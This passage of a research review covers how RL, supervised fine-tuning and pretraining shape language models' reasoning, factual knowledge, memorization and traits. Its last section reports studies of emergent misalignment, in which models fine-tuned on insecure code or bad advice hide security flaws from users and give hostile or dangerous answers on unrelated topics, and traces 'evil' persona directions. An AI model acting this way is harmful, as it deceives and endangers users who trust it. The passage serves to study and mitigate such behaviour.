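Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced the gain from RL to particular points in a model's answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, then generated answers by sampling from the base model except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. At those points, they used the RL model's token. The table compares this hybrid with simpler changes on 120 AIME problems.

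| Model or change | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's top token where the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Use the RL model's token where the models differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The RL model supplied about 4 per cent of the hybrid's tokens, yet the hybrid recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain in pass@1. Starting with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a similar opening matched RL on MATH-500, but the AIME problems are harder and later choices seem to matter more there. Most of these choices don't look like signs of reasoning. In successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary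 changes of wording.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the simplest version of the sharpening claim, that RL just makes the base model's most probable answers more probable. Their sampler aimed to draw each answer in proportion to the fourth power of its original probability. It recovered 18 per cent of the gain on MATH-500 and none on the AIME problems. It often failed to finish its answers, which probably lowered its AIME scores. But RL rewards correct answers whether or not they are probable, so there is no reason to expect the two methods to give the same result.

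At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6 per cent of the AIME problems, the RL model 61.4 per cent and the hybrid 67.5 per cent. The hybrid's lead is statistically significant over the RL model but not over the base model. Taking 92 per cent of whole answers from the RL model and the rest from the base model gave only 61.5 per cent. A model can therefore gain most of the accuracy from RL without losing coverage, although the hybrid must run both models for every token. Low coverage in an RL-trained model doesn't mean that RL taught it nothing useful for hard problems.

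### What would count as a new ability

The two sides disagree partly because their tests differ. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. Coverage at 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) fell on the 2024 AIME, even though pass@1 rose. On BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 coding examples to the training data reversed the direction of the change in coverage on a set of coding problems.

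The choice of k matters because pass@k is most sensitive to problems with a success rate near 1 in k. If RL raises a problem's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1024 rises from about 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The base model could already solve the problem, as 100,000 attempts would have shown, but at k = 1,024 the improvement looks like a new ability. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that RL can expand or reduce coverage in this way without adding any new strategy.

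Sampling can never prove that a base model had no chance of showing an ability, so it cannot establish that an ability is new in that strict sense. A more practical standard is whether the model could have found the solution within the number of attempts available for RL. By that standard, help from a teacher or a new kind of prompt can make an ability newly trainable even if the base model had a tiny chance of success.

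Comparing strategies instead of final answers also leaves it unclear whether RL goes beyond the base model. On 240 questions, RL reduced the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 per cent of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question. The comparison included only 16 base model answers per question, so many of these strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new.

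The length of training is another source of disagreement. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model past its base. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, whose own main comparison used 200 training steps, cite a 2025 study in which prolonged RL did expand coverage. All the experiments described in this section used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit for the largest current models. In April 2026, Meta reported that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, but these scores don't show which problems the base model could have solved with more attempts.

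### Skills and complete solutions

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the effect of RL depends on what the model can do beforehand, so there is no general answer to how far RL goes beyond the base model. Primitives are the separate skills that a solution needs, and paths are complete correct solutions. A model may have all the skills and still never combine them into a complete solution. The paper proposes measuring both before training to predict what RL will do.

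For complete solutions, the measure is pass@K at the largest affordable number of attempts K, which Qu calls full-solution support. To measure the skills, a researcher takes a correct solution from a source other than the trained model and splits it into steps. The untrained model then attempts each step separately, with instructions and the correct intermediate result. The primitive coverage of a problem x is

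c(x) = min_j q_j,

where q_j is the model's success rate on step j. If it performs three necessary steps correctly 99, 95 and 40 per cent of the time, primitive coverage is 0.40. This measure takes the weakest step because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

The two measurements lead to different predictions.

| Complete solutions | Separate skills | Expected result of RL |
|---|---|---|
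| Reachable | Present | Large gain in pass@1, little gain in coverage |
| Rare or absent | Present | Can teach the combination if some training attempts succeed |
| Rare or absent | Missing | Little gain unless other training supplies the skills |
| Reachable | Apparently missing | No prediction, because the skill test is probably wrong |

Qu also suggests giving the model the first t steps of a solution and measuring H(t), how often it completes the rest. If H(t) is much higher than H(0), the model probably struggles to choose or connect the steps. The reported results don't include this measurement.

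The experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 41728 becomes 17284. G adds three to the first digit, modulo 10, so 41728 becomes 71728. Each problem requires two to four operations and includes both F and G. The three starting models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, have between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters.

To create different starting points for RL, Qu fine-tuned some copies of each model on F alone and others on F and G separately. Some copies of both kinds were then trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. Each of the 18 resulting checkpoints made 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems, then received the same 150 GRPO updates. Each cell of the table gives pass@64 before RL, followed by pass@1 after it.

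| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3% → 17% | 2% → 23% | 9% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18% → 45% | 63% → 98% | 7% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 53% → 87% |

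Predicting that RL will help if and only if the model has solved at least one complete test problem is correct for 17 of the 18 checkpoints, compared with only 13 when the prediction is based on whether the model can perform both operations separately. Qu didn't fix a threshold before training, so these are not held-out forecasts.

The exception is the Gemma model trained on F and G. Before RL, it performed both operations almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems, as did the two Qwen models with the same training. No rule based on those measurements could have predicted that only Gemma would improve. According to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL, which was apparently enough for RL to build on. Forecasts should therefore take into account the model's success on the problems that RL will use, although Qu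 reports this count only for Gemma.

The skill test also missed an ability that some models had. After training on F and 300 combinations, all three models almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, but they sometimes used G correctly within a complete solution, and RL improved the models. A skill may therefore be available only in the context where the model learned it.

Qu did not compare the framework with any rival predictor, and acknowledges that the skill measurement may add nothing to the measure of complete solutions. The obvious rival is accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1), which ranks the final results almost as well as pass@64 among the nine checkpoints with some success before RL. The task is also unusually favourable to the framework because its designer knows exactly which skills it requires, whereas a mathematics problem may have several solutions that require different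 skills.

Both measurements use the model's answers, so Qu's study doesn't test whether activations or circuits would give a better forecast. Internal measurements might be most useful where successes are rare. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. A measurement of the model's internals that could detect the missing connection between skills would avoid the need for so many samples.

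## New facts and why fine-tuning teaches them slowly

Unlike RL, SFT can teach a model facts it would never have produced itself, such as the founding year of the invented town of Ostrel. But the model learns such facts slowly, and learning them can damage what it already knew.

### Sorting facts by what the base model can answer

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) questioned Google's PaLM 2-S base model to find out which facts it lacked before they trained it. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which gave 170 answers per question.

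| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. With half the facts unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0 per cent, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had learned all the examples, and test accuracy had fallen to 38.8 per cent. The test questions concerned other facts, so the model was getting worse at using what it had learned in pretraining.

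A simple formula describes the effect well, explaining 86 per cent of the variance in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (N_known / N) − 8.3 · (N_unknown / N),

where N is the size of the dataset and the other two numbers count the examples the model has learned so far. If half the dataset is unknown, learning that half costs about 4 points. The damage was much greater when all the training facts were unknown. Accuracy on highly known test facts was still 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point, but it was 55.8 per cent after 50 epochs.

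The 170 answers therefore predict both how fast the model will learn a fact and whether learning it will do harm. They measure the base model's behaviour rather than its internals, and the study covers only one model. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) extends the idea from categories to learning rates, using medical terms and their catalogue codes. The model learned a pair faster if it already partly associated the term with its code.

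### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage extended to kinds of questions not in the training data. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the late fall in accuracy, which fits that explanation.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models but offered a different explanation. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training data rose to 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training data contained only known facts.

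To find the cause, the researchers taught the model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two intermediate groups mixed name fragments with identifier fragments. Before training, they measured how similar the base model's activations for these names were to its activations for real cities.

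| Names of the 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two fragments replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One fragment replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new places, the drop was 39 points when the names looked like real names and at most 4 when they were identifiers. The model learned every new fact in both cases, so neither a general habit of answering without basis nor a shortage of storage space can easily explain the difference.

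The researchers explain it with a simple model of memory. Each subject has an internal vector k, and the model scores each possible answer y by how well its output vector u_y matches what the memory returns for k. One training step on a new fact with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two vectors are similar. An identifier pushes just as hard but has less overlap with Milan.

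This is one of the better cases for forecasting from internals, since the similarities were measurable before training and ranked the four groups correctly. But there are only four groups, and the theory predicts their order but not the size of the damage. The test also used only one kind of fact, so it doesn't explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage spread to unrelated kinds of questions.

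How much the model learns and forgets also depends on the training method. Updating only the attention layers taught the model about 1 per cent of the new facts and left accuracy on old ones at 93 per cent. Updating only the MLPs had almost the same effect as updating everything. When training penalized the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, it learned nearly all the new facts and lost only about 2 points of accuracy on the old ones.

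### How pretraining stored a fact

A base model that never gives the right answer may still have the fact stored in a form that the question doesn't retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created this situation deliberately by pretraining small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

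The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. The models had already memorized everyone's biography, so fine-tuning only had to teach them to use the biographies to answer questions. Whether this worked depended on how the biographies were written.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
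|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Larger models, more pretraining and different fine-tuning settings did not rescue the models that had seen only one biography per person.

To see why, the researchers trained a probe, a nearly linear classifier, to predict each fact from the pretrained model's activations at different points in a biography. When the model had seen one fixed biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2 per cent of the time until just before the text named it, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model had attached Anya's employer to the whole preceding sequence of birth date, city and university. When the model had seen five wordings of each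 biography with the sentences shuffled, the probe could identify the employer right after the person's name. A question supplies only the name, so fine-tuning can bring out a fact only if the name is enough to retrieve it.

Adding question-and-answer data before post-training, as the Olmo 3 team does, may also make facts easier to bring out later. When pretraining included questions about half the people, accuracy on questions about the other half was 86.6 per cent, even with only one biography per person.

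*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves a similar result for very simple models. In these models, fine-tuning has to cover enough of the phrasings that pretraining used for a kind of fact, but it doesn't have to revisit every stored fact of that kind.

Inaccessible facts are also common in the largest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models have stored nearly all the facts it tests but fail to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them directly. When the models reason before answering, the figure drops to 11 or 12 per cent. So some of the facts that Gekhman and colleagues classed as unknown may have been stored but inaccessible.

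### Building new facts on old ones

Some new facts follow a pattern that the base model already knows. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) constructed such facts by replacing the answers of a known relation, such as the continent a place is in, with arbitrary labels. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", then Paris is a crab and Tokyo is a zebra. They fine-tuned models on some of the places, without revealing the rule, and tested whether the models also labelled places left out of training correctly, such as Munich as a crab.

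Before training, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the activations at the place's name. They reduced each activation to 16 numbers and tested the probe only on names it had not been trained on. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy (minus the score from always guessing the most common answer) correlated with later generalization at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. The model's accuracy on the original relation correlated at only 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the model's accuracy, the number of answers and training examples, and how often the names occur in pretraining text.

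The probe also helped predict individual mistakes. For example, "zebra" was the label for Asia, so a model that called Munich a zebra had chosen the wrong continent's label. For each error, the researchers compared several possible explanations, such as the probe's three highest-ranked answers, and split the credit equally among those that included the wrong answer. The probe's top three received 21.5 per cent of the credit, compared with 11.5 per cent for the pretrained model's own top three. When the researchers shuffled the errors, these shares fell to 8.8 and 7.3 per cent.

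In this study, a measurement of the model's internals predicted the results of training better than the model's answers did. The researchers fixed the probe's settings in advance, but the result is a correlation, and some of the models had already been post-trained. The probe's task is also a small version of the final task, since both the probe and fine-tuning have to group unseen names using a few labelled ones. Yang and Park's best probe was much worse at identifying which models would generalize. Probes may be better at predicting which of many relations a given model will extend than which of many similar models will learn a given task.

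### Which passages a model will memorize

A fine-tuned model may also reproduce passages of its training data word for word, which is a problem if they contain private information. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) forecast which passages a model will memorize. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and other models on a million passages for one epoch. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. For their main tests, they excluded passages the base model could already reproduce.

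Their classifier uses six measurements, one of which describes only how compressible the text is. The others come from the base model and include how surprising it finds the passage and how much one training step on the passage would help:

ΔL(x) = L(θ; x) − L(θ − η∇L(θ; x); x).

Here L is the loss on passage x, θ the base model's weights and η the step size. The researchers discard the step after measuring its effect. Fitting the classifier, which combines the measurements, requires the results of one earlier fine-tuning run but no training of the new model.

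| Type of text | Memorized by Pythia-1.4B | AUC | Share of memorized passages in the top-ranked 1% of a new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% | 0.997 | 94.6% |
| Old books | 0.053% | 0.999 | 97.9% |
| Mathematics | 0.31% | 0.983 | 73.5% |
| Code | 2.56% | 0.944 | 32.8% |
| Chat logs | 4.09% | 0.900 | 7.2% |

The figures in the last two rows are low partly because they have an upper limit. If a model memorizes 4 per cent of passages, the top 1 per cent can contain at most a quarter of them. Compressibility alone had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.78, so most of the accuracy came from the base model's losses and gradients.

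The last column is a held-out forecast because it covers a separate fine-tuning run on passages the classifier had not seen. Classifiers also transferred to other model families, with an average AUC of 0.92. To test whether the forecasts were useful, the researchers removed the top-ranked 10 per cent of passages before fine-tuning a Qwen model. Memorization fell from 3.72 to 1.87 per cent for code and disappeared for web pages and books. Removing a random 10 per cent had little effect.

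The outcome depends on the fine-tuning data as well as the base model. Among passages with similar starting losses and similar one-step gains, the memorized ones usually shared far more phrases with the rest of that data. Predicting memorization also isn't enough to predict whether the model can use what it learned, because, as with Anya's biography, a model that can recite a passage may be unable to answer a question about it.

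### When a new fact spills into other answers

Training a model on one strange passage can affect its answers on other subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,320 short texts into the training of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, one text per run. One text about hurricanes ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also suggested vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

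The researchers measured this spillover as the average of

P_after(word | prompt) / P_before(word | prompt)

over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colours. Of the measurements they took before training, the best predictor was the probability the model gave the key word in the new text. Below about 1 in 1,000 there was spillover, and above it there was very little. The pattern also held among texts with the same key word, for which the denominator is the same, so it doesn't simply result from dividing by small numbers. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce it.

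The researchers then rewrote the texts that caused the most spillover, adding intermediate explanations that made the key word less surprising. This cut spillover by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, which still learned the original text. Simpler rewrites helped less. This is good evidence that surprise contributes to the effect, but the mechanism is unclear. Spillover grew as PaLM 2 memorized the text, but Gemma and Llama did not show this link.

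### Combining and reversing new facts

A model that has learned a fact may still be unable to use it in an inference. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to four models, including GPT-4o. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could combine two of them if they wrote out the intermediate step. Without writing it out, they did no better than chance.

Base models may have little ability to combine two facts without written steps, which would leave fine-tuning little to build on. A later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), tested whether pretraining alone teaches this ability. It began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and even there it mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Copying a better model's internal states improved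 two-step answers in Yang and Park's Pythia tests, but no one appears to have predicted this ability from an unmodified base model.

A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" usually can't name Bob's wife, a separate problem known as the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data and raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on such reversed questions from near zero to 50 per cent. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that overcome the curse and found signs that even then, models store the two directions as separate entries.

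One candidate for predicting whether a model will infer the reverse of a new fact is a bilinear structure in its representations. In this structure, a relation acts roughly like a matrix linking the vectors of two entities, and the same matrix can be used in either direction. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained from scratch on networks of related facts developed this structure. These models could infer reversed facts they had never seen, and editing a fact also changed its reverse. Models without the structure failed at both. A natural next test would be to look for it in an ordinary base model before fine-tuning.

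## Character traits and broad misalignment

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, training on one odd text about joy and vermilion changed a model's answers about sand and skin. Fine-tuning can also spread broader patterns of behavior. If the training examples show an assistant harming its users in one domain, the model may begin to behave badly in many others. A common explanation is that the base model already represents general character traits, such as malice, and that strengthening one of them is the easiest way to fit the examples.

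### From insecure code to hostile answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When a user said they were bored, for example, it suggested looking for expired medicines to take. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

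The control experiments suggest that insecure code alone does not cause broad misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, which in the main dataset hides flaws from people who trust it. Other researchers found the same effect after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent.

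The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

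### Why a broad trait may be easier to learn than a narrow rule

At least two rules fit the insecure-code data. The narrow one is to harm users who ask for code, and the broad one is to harm users whatever they ask. Every training prompt is a coding request, so both rules fit the data equally well. Lovering and colleagues' experiments had the same ambiguity between cues when no training examples contained the spurious cue alone.

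Lack of capacity doesn't explain why models adopt the broad rule. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single low-rank adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. Apart from a scaling factor, such an adapter adds

b (a·x)

to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input and a and b are two trained vectors. It can write only one direction, b, but the strength of b depends on the input. If a·x is about the same for all prompts, the model shifts towards b everywhere. If a·x is near zero except on coding requests, the model shifts only there. The same small adapter could in principle express either rule, so training must favour the broad one for some other reason.

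To find that reason, Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. A solution is efficient if a small change to the model is enough for a low training loss, and stable if the loss stays low when the weights are perturbed. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one by these measures. This would make sense if the starting model already has a direction for general malice. Training would then only have to strengthen that direction, while the narrow rule would also need a condition that limits the malice to code. But efficiency and stability describe solutions that training has already found, so forecasting the outcome would require estimating both from the starting model.

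The trait does not have to come from post-training. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code. It then answered every question with code, so they put their questions in a template for a small web application. With this template, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did after the same fine-tuning. A base model fine-tuned on secure code rarely gave such answers. The exact rates mean little, because a line of code that displays "join my cult" is an example of both insecure code and misalignment.

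Results from sparse autoencoders also fit the explanation. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on prompts unrelated to code. They identified the feature by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so their explanation came after the fact.

### When trait directions form

If training strengthens an existing trait, the trait should be present before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four traits in 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), impoliteness and humor.

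Base models don't reliably follow instructions to play a role, so the researchers described a character instead. A prompt might explain that Alex acts with intent to cause harm and then ask what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. A matching prompt described a harmless Alex. Another language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only coherent ones that showed the intended character. The trait direction v at a given layer is the difference of means between the two sets of continuations. For steering, they scaled it to the model:

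h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖.

Here μ is the average length of the steered model's activations at that layer, so c = 0.1 means a push one tenth as long as a typical activation. Activations change in length during pretraining, so without this scaling, a push of fixed length would be strong at one checkpoint and weak at another. The outcome is how much steering raises the trait's score on 20 neutral prompts.

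Usable directions for traits appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, roughly 13 billion of 5.9 trillion tokens. They may exist earlier, because the method fails until the model can write coherent text. The effect of steering towards evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, whereas the direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, though that is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Early directions could still steer the finished assistant, but later ones generally worked better. By contrast, Du and colleagues found that refusal directions from base models had little effect after post-training.

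Moskvoretskii and colleagues then steered the model with the base model's directions after each stage of post-training. SFT reduced only the effect of the impolite direction, probably because the training examples are polite. The effects of the evil and sycophantic directions fell at the next stage, DPO. RL with automatic checks changed the effects little further. These results measure how strongly a model responds to steering, not how often it is rude or malicious without it. A stage that lowers the response may have weakened the trait or moved it to a direction that the base model's vector no longer matches.

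The main findings also held in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different pretraining data. Its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining, already had usable directions. But evil directions from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens hardly affected the post-trained model, so early directions don't always remain usable.

Transfer shows that a direction persists, but it doesn't show that the trait is easy to teach. The researchers did not measure how many fine-tuning examples a checkpoint needs to become evil or funny. A direct test would apply the same fine-tuning to checkpoints from before and after a trait's direction appears. If the direction makes the trait easier to teach, the later checkpoints should need fewer examples, and the reduction should be larger than for an unrelated behaviour. This comparison is needed because later checkpoints are better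 language models overall and might learn any behaviour from fewer examples.

### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether trait directions cause broad misalignment. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes chosen directions from the activations during training, using the same kind of projection as amnesic probing, without changing the training data. If the model learns the broad rule because these directions make it easy to fit the data, removing them should make the model more likely to learn the narrow rule.

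According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. This is direct evidence of causation, but training a sparse autoencoder for each model and interpreting its features takes considerable work. Two models are also too few to show how general the result is.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, intervened after training instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked attention heads by their role in the resulting misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model lowered misalignment from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent for medical advice, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent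 for finance and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent for sports. The three datasets seem to cause misalignment partly through the same components, but this might be because all three contain written advice.

Earlier work found that models trained on different harmful datasets ended up with very similar misalignment directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the format of the data explains much of this similarity. They repeated the comparison with datasets in other formats, including versions of the same content rewritten as code. One of the datasets contains no harmful advice, only unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

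| Starting model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

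Deleting the medical-advice direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it less misaligned, but deleting the insecure-code direction made it more misaligned. Changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or from code to advice, lowered misalignment rates by an average of 52.5 per cent.

Some of the low similarities may arise because a direction taken from a model trained on code also captures features of code. But the deletion result is hard to explain if every harmful dataset strengthens a single malice direction. The result is compatible with concept ablation, which requires only directions that matter for a particular model and dataset. It also means that finding one malice direction in a base model is not enough to predict what an arbitrary dataset will do.

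### How common the effect is and when it appears

If a broad trait is so easy to learn, emergent misalignment should be common. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, twice each with different seeds. To separate emergent misalignment from the general damage that any fine-tuning can do, they also trained each model on secure code, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one on 240 unfinished sentences.

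Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs. Three others became misaligned in one run. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (correlation 0.67), and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both have more than 200 billion parameters.

The result probably reflects the use of insecure code more than misalignment in general. Other researchers have produced the effect in chat models as small as half a billion parameters by training them on harmful advice. Li and colleagues' work on format suggests that advice produces the effect more easily because it looks much more like the test questions than code does. The choice of test also matters, because completing a sentence is different from answering a user.

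Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training, which lasted about 40 steps. For each affected run, the table shows the last checkpoint without significant misalignment and how much of the coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Run | Last safe step | Share of task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 97% |
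| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |

On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping early. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful about early stopping, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct kept improving at the task after misalignment began in their runs. A checkpoint can also look safe because the test is too small to detect a slight effect.

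The late onset complicates the claim that the broad rule is easier. These models first learned to write insecure code and only later became broadly hostile. Perhaps a general trait becomes the easier way to reduce the loss only once the model has learned the obvious features of the task, but none of these studies tests that.

Fine-tuning may also erode earlier alignment training instead of strengthening a trait. Models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and the size of the change. DeepSeek's base model also changed less than its post-trained version. But Betley and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder was affected more than the post-trained one. A base model has no alignment training to lose, so erosion can't be the whole explanation, but it may account for part of the effect in assistants.

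Evidence on how easily misalignment can be reversed is also mixed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and further training on risky advice could not undo it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. A quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that the misalignment was superficial, unless the two datasets match in features such as length.

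### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Even a badly affected model answers many questions normally. Zhang and colleagues tested whether activations from before the harmful fine-tuning predict which ones it will answer badly. They used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, several harmful datasets, 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 ordinary user questions. For each question, they took the activation a of the prompt alone and measured its squared projection onto each of 150 random directions d_j:

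z_j = (a · d_j)².

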